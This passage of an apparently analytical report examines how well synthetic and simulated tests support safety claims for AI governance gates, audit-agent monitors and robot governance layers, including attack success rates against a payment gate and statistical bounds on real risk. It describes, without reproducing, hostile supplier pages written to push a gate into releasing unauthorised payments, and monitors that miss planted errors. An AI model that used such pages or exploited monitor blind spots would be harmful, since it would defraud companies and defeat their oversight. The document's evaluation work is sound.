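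For the second test, the researchers wrote 150 scenarios based on European Union and Austrian law and provisionally labelled 50 to allow, 50 to review and 50 to deny. They also added two existing policy engines, OPA and Cedar, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, to the systems being tested. They froze every system's decisions before two people with relevant experience labelled the scenarios separately, without seeing the provisional labels or any system's output. The two labellers agreed on every case, with 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny.

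| System | GovernBench: accuracy | GovernBench: attacks that succeeded | 150 scenarios: accuracy | 150 scenarios: wrongly allowed | 150 scenarios: wrongly sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWeave | 98.88% | 0% | 80.00% | 0 | 30 |
| Role-based | 58.64% | 71.42% | 24.00% | 0 | 114 |
| Attribute-based | 49.47% | 85.69% | 42.67% | 14 | 72 |
| OPA | not run | not run | 80.00% | 0 | 30 |
| Cedar | not run | not run | 80.00% | 0 | 30 |
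| Gemma 4 31B | not run | not run | 97.33% | 0 | 4 |

An attack succeeded if the system allowed an action that the oracle had marked for review or denial. VeriWeave allowed no such action in any of the 60,000 cases. Among the simpler systems, the paper lists a false-allow rate of 0.5053 for the role-based one, but that figure fits only the attribute-based one. False allows are a kind of error, so their rate cannot exceed a system's total error rate, which is 0.4136 for the role-based system and 0.5053 for the attribute-based system.

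VeriWeave looks far safer than both simpler systems on GovernBench. On the 150 scenarios, however, neither VeriWeave nor the role-based system had any false allows. The role-based system achieved this by sending 134 of the 150 actions to a person, 20 of them correctly, so its zero is weak evidence that it recognises danger well, as it would be for a gate that refuses everything. In this test, VeriWeave had a safety advantage only over the attribute-based system. Its advantage over the role-based system was that it saved human work by referring only 50 actions.

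This doesn't refute the result on GovernBench. Only 70 of the 150 scenarios gave a system the chance to allow something it shouldn't, and no failures in 70 attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of about 4 per cent. The two sets also differ in subject, mix of cases and source of labels, so comparing them is not a clean test of whether performance transfers. But the second set does undermine any general claim that VeriWeave prevents dangerous approvals that simpler systems let through. The simpler systems did badly on GovernBench partly because the cases depended on requirements for evidence and review that those systems could not represent. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle there judges evidence and review by the same rules that they built VeriWeave to apply.

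The 150 scenarios allow a cleaner comparison, because the cases and VeriWeave's decisions stay fixed while only the labels change. The researchers' provisional labels differed from the annotators' in 30 cases, and in each the researchers had chosen review where the annotators chose to allow. All 30 of VeriWeave's errors were of that kind, so it seems to have matched the provisional labels in every case. It scored 80 per cent on the annotators' labels and would have scored 100 per cent on its developers' labels.

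The annotators weren't necessarily right. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues describe their policy as deliberately more conservative, and a company might well prefer 30 needless reviews to one wrong approval. The two annotators also agreed on all 150 decisions, which suggests that the scenarios were fairly clear-cut, unlike many real requests. But needless reviews add to reviewers' workload, and the researchers warn that overloaded reviewers may start to approve mechanically or that teams may bypass the gate. Neither would show up as an error in the benchmark.

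When the researchers gave OPA and Cedar equivalent policies, both made the same number and kind of errors as VeriWeave. The 80 per cent figure therefore mostly measures the policy, not VeriWeave's engine. The result also illustrates the weakness of differential testing, because the three implementations agreed with one another even where they differed from the annotators. Gemma came closest to the annotators, wrongly sending one permissible action and three prohibited ones to review. However, this was one model with one prompt, and its decisions are not guaranteed to be repeatable, as those of fixed rules are.

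The 95 per cent confidence interval for VeriWeave's accuracy, 98.76 to 98.99 per cent, describes variation among 30 batches from one generator. It would be just as narrow if the generator omitted a common kind of request or the oracle applied the policy incorrectly.

### What removing one control at a time can show

GovernBench better supports a different claim. The researchers removed six of VeriWeave's controls one at a time and reran the cases, a procedure called ablation.

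| Control removed | What the control does | Cases wrongly allowed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence gate | Requires an acceptable document of each required type | 28.73% |
| Deny precedence | Lets a prohibition override any permission | 21.15% |
| Fail-safe for unknown actions | Sends an action to review if no rule applies | 12.84% |
| Human review | Reserves certain actions for a person even when the evidence is complete | 8.90% |
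| Temporal replay | Applies the version of the rules that was in force at the time | 6.65% |
| Contradiction check | Detects evidence that conflicts with other evidence | 0.08% |

With all six controls in place, there were no wrong approvals. These runs support the claim that each control prevents some wrong approvals on these cases that the other five miss. The full and reduced versions were tested with the same generator and oracle, as a fair comparison requires.

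The table's ranking of the controls is less reliable, because the percentages depend on the mix of cases the researchers chose. If the generator had produced half as many unknown actions, the figure for the fail-safe would probably have been about half as large. A company whose departments often file conflicting documents might need the contradiction check more than any other control, even though its figure in the table is small. Only a record of real requests could show which control matters most in practice.

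### Errors planted in audit documents

Developers often have good reasons to use synthetic data. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) points out that records of real agent sessions may contain e-mails or travel details that a company can't reuse for tests, and that before launch there may be too few records to test with. Synthetic cases also let a tester create rare events on demand. A firm might wait years to see a forged approval together with a change of bank account, but a generator can produce a thousand variations of that case.

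Synthetic cases also have a known correct answer, at least where the answer is a matter of fact. If a tester changes one figure on an invoice so that the total no longer adds up, anyone can check the error. Oracle circularity is a much smaller problem with such planted errors, although the tester still chooses which errors to plant.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) studies software that monitors an AI system as it checks financial documents for an audit. Confidentiality ruled out controlled experiments on clients' documents, and nobody could be certain which real files were free of errors. The researchers therefore generated 120 bundles of ten documents each, including invoices, purchase orders and bank statements from fictional manufacturers. Twenty bundles were clean. Each of the other 100 contained exactly one error, such as a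 mismatched quantity or an impossible sequence of dates, at one of four levels of difficulty. Separate software confirmed that each error was in its intended place.

The AI system processed clean and faulty versions of the documents for 100 companies, plus the 20 clean bundles, which made 220 runs. It was an early version with two known defects. One component read every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents never received any. The monitors raised 10,453 findings, and their pattern was the same whether or not the documents contained an error. The researchers had expected variation in the findings to distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

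Synthetic data supports this negative result well. The paired runs show that these monitors, attached to this system, could not reveal the planted errors. Without known errors, a company might have taken thousands of findings as a sign that the monitors were working. The experiment can't show how often other systems have such defects, or whether the monitors would detect errors once somebody repaired this system. Boston and colleagues present the later stages of their approach as predictions.

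The simulator also introduced an error into the study. The monitoring system sent 243 findings to people as critical and left the other 10,210 to automatic tracking, which the paper presents as a 43-fold reduction in human work. But 220 of the 243 came from a single monitor that reported in every run that documents were missing, because the simulator had counted hidden files that Apple computers create and expected 20 documents where only ten existed. A footnote explains this, while the abstract describes the monitor as having identified "an integration gap". The researchers note that the reduction would be even larger without these findings. However, about nine in ten of the findings sent to people concerned the test environment rather than the system under test.

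### Simulated robots and the settings behind the scores

Robot simulators are another place where an author's assumptions can reappear as results. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests a governance layer that checks a robot's actions before they start, monitors them as they proceed and intervenes if something goes wrong. In 1,000 trials with a simulated robot arm on a mobile base, the layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions and detected 61.3 per cent of violations that began during an action, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

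The second figure depends heavily on a probability that the researchers set between 0.3 and 0.9 for different environments. The software used this probability in a random draw to decide whether the monitor detected a violation, so no simulated sensor had to recognise a person or measure a force well enough to raise an alarm. The detection rate for people who came too close, 24.8 per cent, also depends on how the environments were set up. The monitor responded to that signal in only one of the four environments, and the trials were spread evenly across them.

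Qin and colleagues raise the possibility of circularity and respond by varying the setting from 0 to 1. Detection rose from zero to 96.4 per cent, and the share of unsafe actions that continued fell from 79.6 per cent to zero. Both measures improved as the setting rose, so these results do not show the genuine trade-off that Qin and colleagues claim. The missing downside is false alarms, which they do not report for the sweep. The sweep also cannot show which setting corresponds to a real camera in a dusty warehouse.

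The comparison with other designs is more informative, though its result almost follows from how those designs are defined. Two systems that checked actions only beforehand stopped as many unauthorised actions as the full layer did, but detected none of the violations that arose later. A designer can conclude that checking an action beforehand does not replace monitoring it while it runs. Qin and colleagues say that tests on real robots are still needed to account for physical constraints, sensor noise and communication delays, and they do not claim that the layer would transfer to every robot without adaptation.

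The same team turned its approach to governance into a benchmark, *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), and scored four systems on 125 scenarios in simulated homes. The scenarios tested whether a system used forbidden abilities, noticed changed conditions, recovered from faults, coped with software upgrades and obeyed a human override. The researchers wrote the table of permissions that determined the correct answers. A planner with added governance features scored 0.94 out of 1, and the other three scored between 0.58 and 0.72.

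The winning planner had a permission checker, a detector for changed conditions, a version checker, a limiter on recovery attempts and a logger. These closely match what the benchmark measures. To answer the objection that this match built in the result, the researchers included two systems modelled on published robot planners. But they programmed simplified versions of both, and one avoided many forbidden actions because they had given it low confidence in abilities that often happened to be forbidden. All four systems scored almost exactly 1 on recovery from faults, so those scenarios were too easy to separate them.

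The benchmark does support the claim that success rates alone can mislead buyers of robots. Three of the systems completed between 88.0 and 89.6 per cent of tasks but differed considerably in how well they kept to the rules. The governed planner kept to them best but completed only 69.6 per cent. A company that compared only success rates would have missed this difference and chosen one of the other systems. Qin and colleagues write that the benchmark's external validity, meaning whether its scores predict what happens after deployment, "remains undemonstrated". They propose to compare scores with later incident rates and audit findings, and to have independent experts review the permission tables.

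### Comparing synthetic cases with human-written and real ones

A more direct approach is to compare synthetic test data with test data written by people. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used language models to generate new versions of two human-written reading-comprehension benchmarks, one about negation and one about quantities. The generated questions were often valid by the original guidelines and cost far less, but they were easier for language models than the human-written questions.

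A benchmark can therefore overstate what a model can do even if every generated question is clear, relevant and correctly labelled, because the questions may be too easy. The study was about reading comprehension, not safety, but the same could happen with attacks on a payment gate. If a language model writes the hostile supplier pages, each page may be a real attempt at fraud but still be easier to resist than one written by a patient criminal.

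SynAE, the framework by Wang and colleagues, offers a way to measure such differences for agents that use software tools. It compares a synthetic dataset with a real one on three properties:

- Validity is whether the recorded tool calls and answers accomplish the task in the instructions. A language model judges this unless the user supplies a rule.
- Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data resembles the real data, for example in the length of requests, the tools that agents use and the order in which they use them.
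- Diversity is how much the cases differ from one another.

The researchers conclude that no single measure is enough. A thousand copies of one genuine payment request would be valid and realistic but would test only one thing. Diversity is also insufficient by itself, since a varied set of strange requests could resemble nothing a company receives. Fidelity also matters because a language model under test may behave differently when it detects that a case is artificial.

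Two of SynAE's fidelity measures are directly relevant to safety claims. Both run several agents on the real and the synthetic tasks. One compares the agents' success rates on the two sets, and the other checks whether the agents rank in the same order on both. A synthetic benchmark that preserved the ranking but inflated every agent's success rate by ten percentage points would support claims about which agent does better, but not claims about how often an agent succeeds.

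Fidelity is the only one of the three properties that requires real data, so a developer can't measure it for a product that nobody has used yet, which is when synthetic data is most tempting. This is less of a problem when real data exists but is private, because a bank, for example, can compare synthetic requests with its confidential records internally and publish only the scores. Wang and colleagues used three published benchmarks as their "real" data, with between 200 and 260 examples each. Their experiments test whether SynAE detects differences between two datasets, but not whether a good SynAE score predicts how an agent performs with actual customers. Testing that would require records from actual customers.

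## How far simulated passes can lower an estimate of real risk

A company that has tested its payment gate on thousands of simulated requests may want to use the results to estimate an upper limit on how often the gate will fail on real ones. Several statistical methods can do this, but all of them require evidence about how simulated requests relate to real ones, which more simulation does not provide.

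### 60,000 simulated passes and 300 real ones

Let p be the share of requests in which the gate releases an unauthorised payment, and let n be the number of requests in a test. If the requests are independent of one another, the probability that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a test would finish without failures less than 5 per cent of the time. An engineer who sees no failures can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than the bound.

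After 300 passes, the bound is about 1 in 100. VeriWeave made no wrong approval in 60,000 generated cases, which gives a bound of about 1 in 20,000. It takes about 30,000 passes to support the claim that the gate releases fewer than one unauthorised payment in 10,000 requests. Assessors of driverless cars use the same arithmetic to work out how many miles a car must cover.

If the 300 passes are a random sample of the company's real requests, the bound of 1 in 100 applies to its real requests. The bound of 1 in 20,000 applies only to requests the generator would produce, and it would be the same even if the generator omitted a common kind of attack.

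Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that the reliability of one operating system differs greatly from site to site. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

The assumption of independence can also fail. If the generator fills in 200 templates with 300 suppliers each, and the gate treats all requests from a template alike, the 60,000 requests amount to 200 trials. The bound is then about 1.5 per cent, even if the population consists only of such templates. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how such dependence changes the confidence that tests can justify.

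### The false clearance rate

To connect the two populations, imagine that engineers rebuild every real request in the simulator, so that each has a simulated result and a real one. A false clearance is a request that passes in simulation and fails in reality. Define:

- r = the share of real requests that fail
- s = the share whose simulated versions fail
- f = the false clearance rate, P(real failure given simulated pass)
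- g = P(real failure given simulated failure)

Every request either passes or fails in simulation, so

r = (1 − s)f + sg

If almost everything passes in simulation, s is close to zero, so the real failure rate r is close to the false clearance rate f. The simulated passes contain no information about f.

Suppose the company runs 300 matched pairs and every request passes in both settings. The zero-failure bound for f is then 1 per cent. If the 60,000 generated requests resemble real ones closely enough to bound s at 1 in 20,000, then r is at most f + s, or 1.005 per cent. But the 300 real passes alone bound r at 1 per cent, so the simulated passes have not lowered the bound. To get f below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 matched pairs without a false clearance, and 30,000 real passes would give the same bound on r without a simulator. Researchers in several fields have measured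 false clearances by repeating simulated tests in the real world.

Simulation can still reduce the risk itself. If developers find a failure in simulation and fix its cause, r may fall, though nobody can say by how much.

### Requests that the generator never produces

Some real requests have no simulated counterpart. In an earlier example, a manager's approval lapsed when the manager left the company, and no generated request recorded whether managers still worked there. Let u be the share of real requests outside the generator's range, a the failure rate among requests inside it, and b the failure rate among those outside. Then

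r = (1 − u)a + ub

If u is 2 per cent and nobody knows anything about b, b could be 1, meaning that all these requests fail. If 60,000 passes limit a to 1 in 20,000, the upper bound on r is 0.98 × 0.00005 + 0.02, or about 2.005 per cent. A billion passes would lower it only to about 2 per cent.

Counting every uncovered case as a failure is the same conservative step that Littlewood and Strigini recommend when a calculation depends on an assumption. The assessor estimates how often the assumption holds and supposes that the system fails whenever the assumption is false.

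The company can lower the bound by testing the uncovered requests to learn about b, or by designing the gate to refer anything unfamiliar to a person, as VeriWeave does when no rule applies. Referral turns possible losses into extra work, but only for requests that the gate detects as unfamiliar. The gate would not refer a request from a departed manager, because the request looks ordinary.

The company also has to estimate u. If it checks 300 real requests and finds that the generator could have produced all of them, u could still be as high as 1 per cent.

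### A general bound on the change of domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a more general relation. They wanted to know when a classifier that has learned from one kind of data, such as one group's e-mail, will work on another. Their first theorem holds for any fixed decision rule, so it also covers a gate tested on simulated requests and used on real ones:

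R ≤ S + D + L

- R is the gate's error rate on real requests, counting wrong verdicts of every kind.
- S is its error rate on simulated requests.
- D measures how far apart the two populations are. For any set of requests, such as "invoices in euros", take the difference between its share of simulated requests and its share of real ones. D is twice the largest such difference over all possible sets.
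- L is the average disagreement between the simulation's oracle and the correct verdicts in reality, taken over simulated or real requests, whichever average is smaller.

Only S comes from the simulation. If 2 per cent of real requests lie outside the generator's range, the set of those requests alone makes D at least 4 per cent, so this bound is looser than the coverage calculation. D also cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples without further assumptions, because there are far too many sets to compare. Calculating L requires the correct verdicts for real requests, which the company lacks.

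Ben-David and colleagues replace D with a measure that considers only the sets on which two rules from a limited class can disagree. Training a classifier to tell simulated requests from real ones gives an approximation of this measure. The worse the classifier does, the more alike the populations are. This requires real requests but not the correct verdicts on them. Their second theorem replaces L with λ, the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class achieves on the two populations. If λ is large, no rule in the class works well on both, and a good score in simulation is a poor guide to performance on real requests. Estimating λ again requires correct verdicts on real requests.

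The second theorem also adds an allowance for sampling error:

4 × √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of requests from each population, δ is the accepted chance of error, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is. With 10,000 requests from each population, 95 per cent confidence and a fairly simple class (d = 10), the allowance is 57 percentage points. With a million requests from each, it is still about 7 points. The theorem shows what can go wrong between simulation and use, but no sample that a company is likely to have would be large enough for it to certify a rate of 1 in 10,000.

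### Correcting a simulator with matched trials

A company with some matched trials and many further simulated ones can combine them validly. The method works best for outcomes that occur fairly often, so take needless referrals, in which the gate asks a person about a payment it should have released. Let M be the average real result in n matched trials, B the average simulated result in the same trials, and A the average simulated result in k further trials. The estimate of the real average is

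M + β(A − B)

where β is a weight. Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate, meaning a quantity that varies with the one of interest and has a known or cheaply estimated average.

Suppose the gate needlessly refers 12 per cent of 300 real requests, 10 per cent of their simulated versions, and 9 per cent of 100,000 further simulated requests. With β = 1, the estimate is 12 + (9 − 10) = 11 per cent. The simulator understates the rate by two points, and the 300 requests happened to be slightly harder than usual, which we could not have learned from the real results alone.

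With β = 1, the formula can also be written as A + (M − B), the average of many simulated results plus a correction from real data. Machine-learning researchers call this prediction-powered inference. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the idea to survey sampling in the 1970s and to work on missing data in the 1990s.

The simulator can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, because the same bias appears in A and B and cancels. This works only if the further simulated requests come from the same population as the matched ones. The company could rebuild the further requests from its logs. If it invented them, the difference between A and B might partly reflect how the generator writes requests, which would bias the estimate.

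Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the gain for the best choice of β. Let ρ be the correlation between simulated and real results across matched trials. The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would fluctuate from sample to sample, is the variance from n real trials alone multiplied by

1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

When simulated trials are abundant, k/(k + n) approaches 1 and the factor approaches 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.9 that limit is 0.19, so 300 real trials combined with simulation provide as much information about the average as about 1,580 real trials (300 ÷ 0.19) would without simulation.

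| Correlation ρ | Share of variance left | Real trials that 300 matched trials are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 400 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 590 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1,580 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 15,100 |

The gain is modest unless simulated and real results are highly correlated case by case. A simulator that refers exactly the right share of requests, 11 per cent, is useless here if it refers the wrong ones.

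### Results from driving, robots and language models

Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested the method on real driving. Their simulator reconstructs recorded scenes, so they could compare what a car did on the road with what the same driving policy did in the reconstruction. For intersections, they estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle using 138 matched scenes and 781 further simulated ones. The real and simulated distances in the matched scenes had a correlation of 0.995. Adding the simulated scenes reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9 per cent, and matching that precision with road data alone would have taken 807 scenes. On curved roads, with 75 matched scenes and 423 further simulated ones, the variance for the same measure fell by 69.5 per cent.

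At a correlation of 0.995, unlimited simulation would have removed about 99 per cent of the variance, so the number of simulated scenes was the main limit on the gain at intersections. This case is unusually favourable because the simulator replayed recorded scenes and both measures in the experiment were averages of quantities that every scene produces. The other measure was distance from the centre of the lane, and neither was a crash rate. The researchers state that their method covers averages, not rare extremes, and assumes test scenes drawn at random from the conditions of use, whereas real collections tend to favour interesting or dangerous scenes.

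Their experiment with a four-legged robot went much less well. They measured how closely the robot kept to a commanded speed in 200 matched trials and 400 further simulated ones. The correlation was 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance by only 0.3 per cent. They then trained a model on some of the matched trials to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. With 50 training trials, the correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance was still only about 6 per cent lower than with real trials alone. The paper equates a gain of this size with 38 per cent more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the trials used for training.

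Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, warn that the confidence intervals in *Sim2Val* can be too narrow in small samples because they rely on a variance estimate that may be too low. In a test that used one simulator in place of reality, the intervals seemed to become less reliable as the number of simulated trials grew. Their own method, SureSim, produces intervals that are valid for any number of trials.

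SureSim was tested on a robot arm that picks up objects, with 60 matched trials in each experiment. When the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, it reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25 per cent, whereas the variance formula would give a reduction of nearly half. At a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was about 20 per cent. With a different set of starting positions, the correlation was −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

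For language models, the expensive measurement is often a person's judgement. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, used 16,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They estimated the relative strength of 20 models from a small number of the human choices and GPT-4o-mini's choices for all the comparisons. The combined estimate was as precise as one based on 20 to 25 per cent more human choices alone. With other AI judges, the gain ranged from 20 to 35 per cent. In separate experiments on image classifiers and on models that predict the effects of protein mutations, it was about 50 per cent.

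The prompts in Chatbot Arena came from real users and only the additional judgements were synthetic, so the experiment avoided the problem of real requests that a generator never produces. Boyeau and colleagues also warn that their standard guarantees fail if the human-labelled cases do not represent the cases that arise in use, and they derive a variant for some shifts of this kind.

With large samples, even a very poor AI judge does no harm, as they report, because the method can reduce the weight of its judgements to zero. But that weight has to be estimated, which is harder with small samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows for normally distributed data that the method helps only above a minimum number of real labels, and that it always does worse than real data alone when the predictions are uncorrelated with the real labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also concludes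 that only highly accurate predictions help when labels are few. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its sample-size formulas differed noticeably from simulated results with fewer than 20 labelled cases. To address this problem, *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) adjusts the reliance on synthetic judgements as evidence about their accuracy comes in, and returns to real data when they are poor.

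### Failures too rare to estimate a correlation

If the gate releases an unauthorised payment in 1 of 10,000 requests, there is a 97 per cent chance that it releases none in 300 real requests. If all 300 real results are passes, they have no variance, so their correlation with the simulated results is undefined. An analyst who mistakenly put zero variance into the formula would get an interval of zero width around a failure rate of zero.

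The figure of 1,580 trials therefore can't be used in the zero-failure bound. Counting 300 real trials as 1,580 passes would lower the bound from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 530. But that gain depends on a correlation between simulated and real results, and nobody has seen a real failure that the simulator could have predicted.

Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, worked out what matters for rare failures. As failures become rarer, the share of variance left approaches

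1 − recall × precision

Recall is the share of actual failures that the simulator predicts, and precision is the share of its predicted failures that are correct. A simulator that predicted 80 per cent of unauthorised payments, with half its alarms correct, would leave 60 per cent of the variance in the risk estimate. A simulator that always predicts failure has perfect recall but almost no precision, so it doesn't reduce the variance.

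A simulator can match reality closely on ordinary days and still predict extreme days poorly. In a test on a synthetic model of an electricity network, outage rates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. A machine-learning model trained on extreme days removed 60 to 64 per cent of the variance. One trained on ordinary days removed 34 per cent at the highest outage rate, 5 per cent at 1 in 10,000, and nothing at lower rates. Even a hypothetical stand-in that had a 0.98 correlation with the network's load would remove only 54 per cent at the highest outage rate and 38 per cent at the lowest.

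Iyanda and Arief's method also needs observed failures. With about two observed outages, it could increase the variance of the estimate, and its intervals missed the true value too often. They advise waiting for about 20 before using it. If one request in 10,000 led to an unauthorised payment, observing 20 failures would take about 200,000 real trials. Iyanda and Arief could run that many because the trials that stood in for real ones in their comparison were also simulated.

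### Simulation as prior evidence

Bayesian statistics offers another way to use simulated passes. The assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure rate before the real trials, and updates it with the results. Simulation can help to set the prior. A simple version starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then counts each simulated pass as a fraction w of a real one. After 60,000 simulated and 300 real passes, there is a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below

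1 − 0.05^(1/(301 + 60,000w))

| Weight of a simulated pass, w | Upper limit after 300 real passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 300 |
| 0 | 1 in 100 |

The estimate of real risk varies 200-fold with w, and the real trials barely affect it when w is large. Evidence for a particular w would have to come from comparing simulated results with real ones, which are as scarce as before. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when few or no failures have been observed, the conclusions are so sensitive to assumptions in the prior that the reasoning can become dangerously unsound.

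Its remedy is conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the part of the prior that they can defend, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 20,000". They then use whichever prior fits that statement and leads to the least confidence in the system. Suppose the company wants to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 80 per cent of the probability at exactly 1 in 20,000 and 20 per cent just above 1 in 1,000. After n real passes, confidence in the claim is

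0.8(0.99995)ⁿ / (0.8(0.99995)ⁿ + 0.2(0.999)ⁿ)

With 300 real passes, confidence rises from 80 to 84 per cent. It reaches 95 per cent after about 1,640, roughly half the 3,000 or so needed under the zero-failure bound, although the two 95 per cent figures do not mean quite the same thing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly suggests that the method could make testing feasible for autonomous vehicles if confidence is already fairly high. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends the caution to incomplete records, advising assessors who do not know which kinds of failure occurred to take the lowest confidence across the possibilities. But the initial 80 per cent has to allow for the chance that the simulator is wrong, and the 60,000 simulated passes do not measure that chance.

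For very low failure rates, Littlewood and Strigini argue that the prior has to contain nearly the whole conclusion. They consider software that has run for t₀ hours without failure. For an observer with almost no prior opinion, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after a thousand hours without failure, this observer can expect an even chance of another thousand. Some aviation systems are required to fail less than once in a billion hours. The observer would have to watch such a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to expect an even chance of a billion more.

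A stronger prior doesn't remove the difficulty. In one example, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but it is tested for only a thousand. An observer who puts that chance at 50 per cent after a failure-free test must have put it at about 46 per cent beforehand, so the test added about four percentage points. A company could simulate a billion hours, but that would justify such a prior only if the company had equally strong evidence that the simulator modelled such rare failures correctly.

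Littlewood and Strigini accept that extremely reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody can know a new system is that reliable before it has had a great deal of use. They think combining different kinds of evidence helps only slightly. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability by statistical testing.

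Littlewood and Strigini discuss an alternative, which is to design the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed assessors to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. The payment gate's owner could ask the bank to enforce its own daily limit, which would cap the loss from a failure that neither the simulations nor the 300 real trials revealed.

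## Medical devices: simulated patients and clinical evidence

Regulators of medical devices, like the payment gate's owner, must decide how much real evidence a simulation may replace. Manufacturers have submitted simulations to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for many years, and the agency has a written method for judging them. The FDA treats a model's credibility as trust in its predictions for one context of use.

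### From a question to a decision in nine steps

The method appears in FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Pathmanathan (2024) presented the method as nine steps in a webinar of the same title.

The manufacturer begins with a question of interest, which must be about the real world, not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. Pathmanathan's better example is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads it is likely to meet, such as the repeated squeezing of an implant in an artery. The manufacturer then states the context of use, which in this example is to combine the model's predictions with fatigue tests on physical samples to estimate a margin of safety.

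The third step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision that harms somebody. CMAC's *Stage 3*, a guide to risk assessment for models that cites the ASME standard, gives its two components:

- Model influence is how much the decision depends on the simulation, compared with other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the model were wrong.

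To judge model risk, assessors usually rate influence and consequence as low, medium or high and combine the ratings by judgement, although the risk is sometimes described as influence times consequence. If a fractured implant could kill a patient, the consequence is high whatever evidence the manufacturer has. The influence is medium if engineers also test physical samples, and high if the simulation replaces those tests.

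In the fourth step, the manufacturer chooses among eight kinds of evidence that the model is credible.

| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Code verification | The software solves its equations correctly |
| Calibration | The model fits the data that set its parameters |
| Bench validation | Predictions match laboratory tests |
| In vivo validation | Predictions match measurements in living subjects |
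| Population-based validation | Simulated patients as a group resemble real patients as a group |
| Emergent behaviour | The model reproduces known effects that nobody built into it |
| Plausibility | The equations and assumptions are reasonable |
| Calculation verification in the context of use | Numerical errors and uncertain inputs have a tolerable effect on the results that matter |

According to Pathmanathan, V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers can validate a model against well-controlled bench tests. The FDA extended V&V 40's approach to models for which such tests are unavailable. The agency recommends that every submission include code verification, calculation verification, and either validation or other evidence that the model reproduces real behaviour. A manufacturer could therefore submit calibration or plausibility evidence where validation is missing. Both are weaker than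 validation, and calibration is partly circular because it compares the model with the data used to fit it.

The fifth step sets a quality target for each piece of evidence, with higher targets for higher model risk. For bench validation, the manufacturer might test one sample, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion. In the sixth step, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence would be sufficient, ideally in a discussion with the FDA before collecting it. This makes it harder to choose a lenient standard after seeing the results.

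The manufacturer then collects the evidence, judges whether it is adequate and writes a report. The judgment depends partly on how close the predictions are to the safety threshold. If the model predicts that an implant will survive three times the required load, a 10 per cent error in the model would not change the decision, but it could if the predicted margin were 5 per cent.

The guidance does not specify how much credibility is enough for a submission. That is a matter of engineering and clinical judgement, which the manufacturer has to record where a reviewer can dispute it.

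The guidance also covers only models built from physical or biological equations. The FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* states that the guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. If a model combines both approaches, the guidance covers only the equation-based part. It therefore does not cover a neural network that generates patient records or a language model that plays a patient, and it would not cover most of the generators used to test governance mechanisms. Developers of these generators could follow the first three steps, but the FDA has not endorsed the remaining steps as a way to establish that such a generator is realistic.

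Even where the method applies, the data it needs often do not exist. The FDA programme reports that many established models have never been rigorously evaluated, and that good measurements from living people are scarce.

### Three hundred simulated people with diabetes

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller, which is software that decides how much insulin to give. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar. Developers once tested new controllers on animals before trying them on people.

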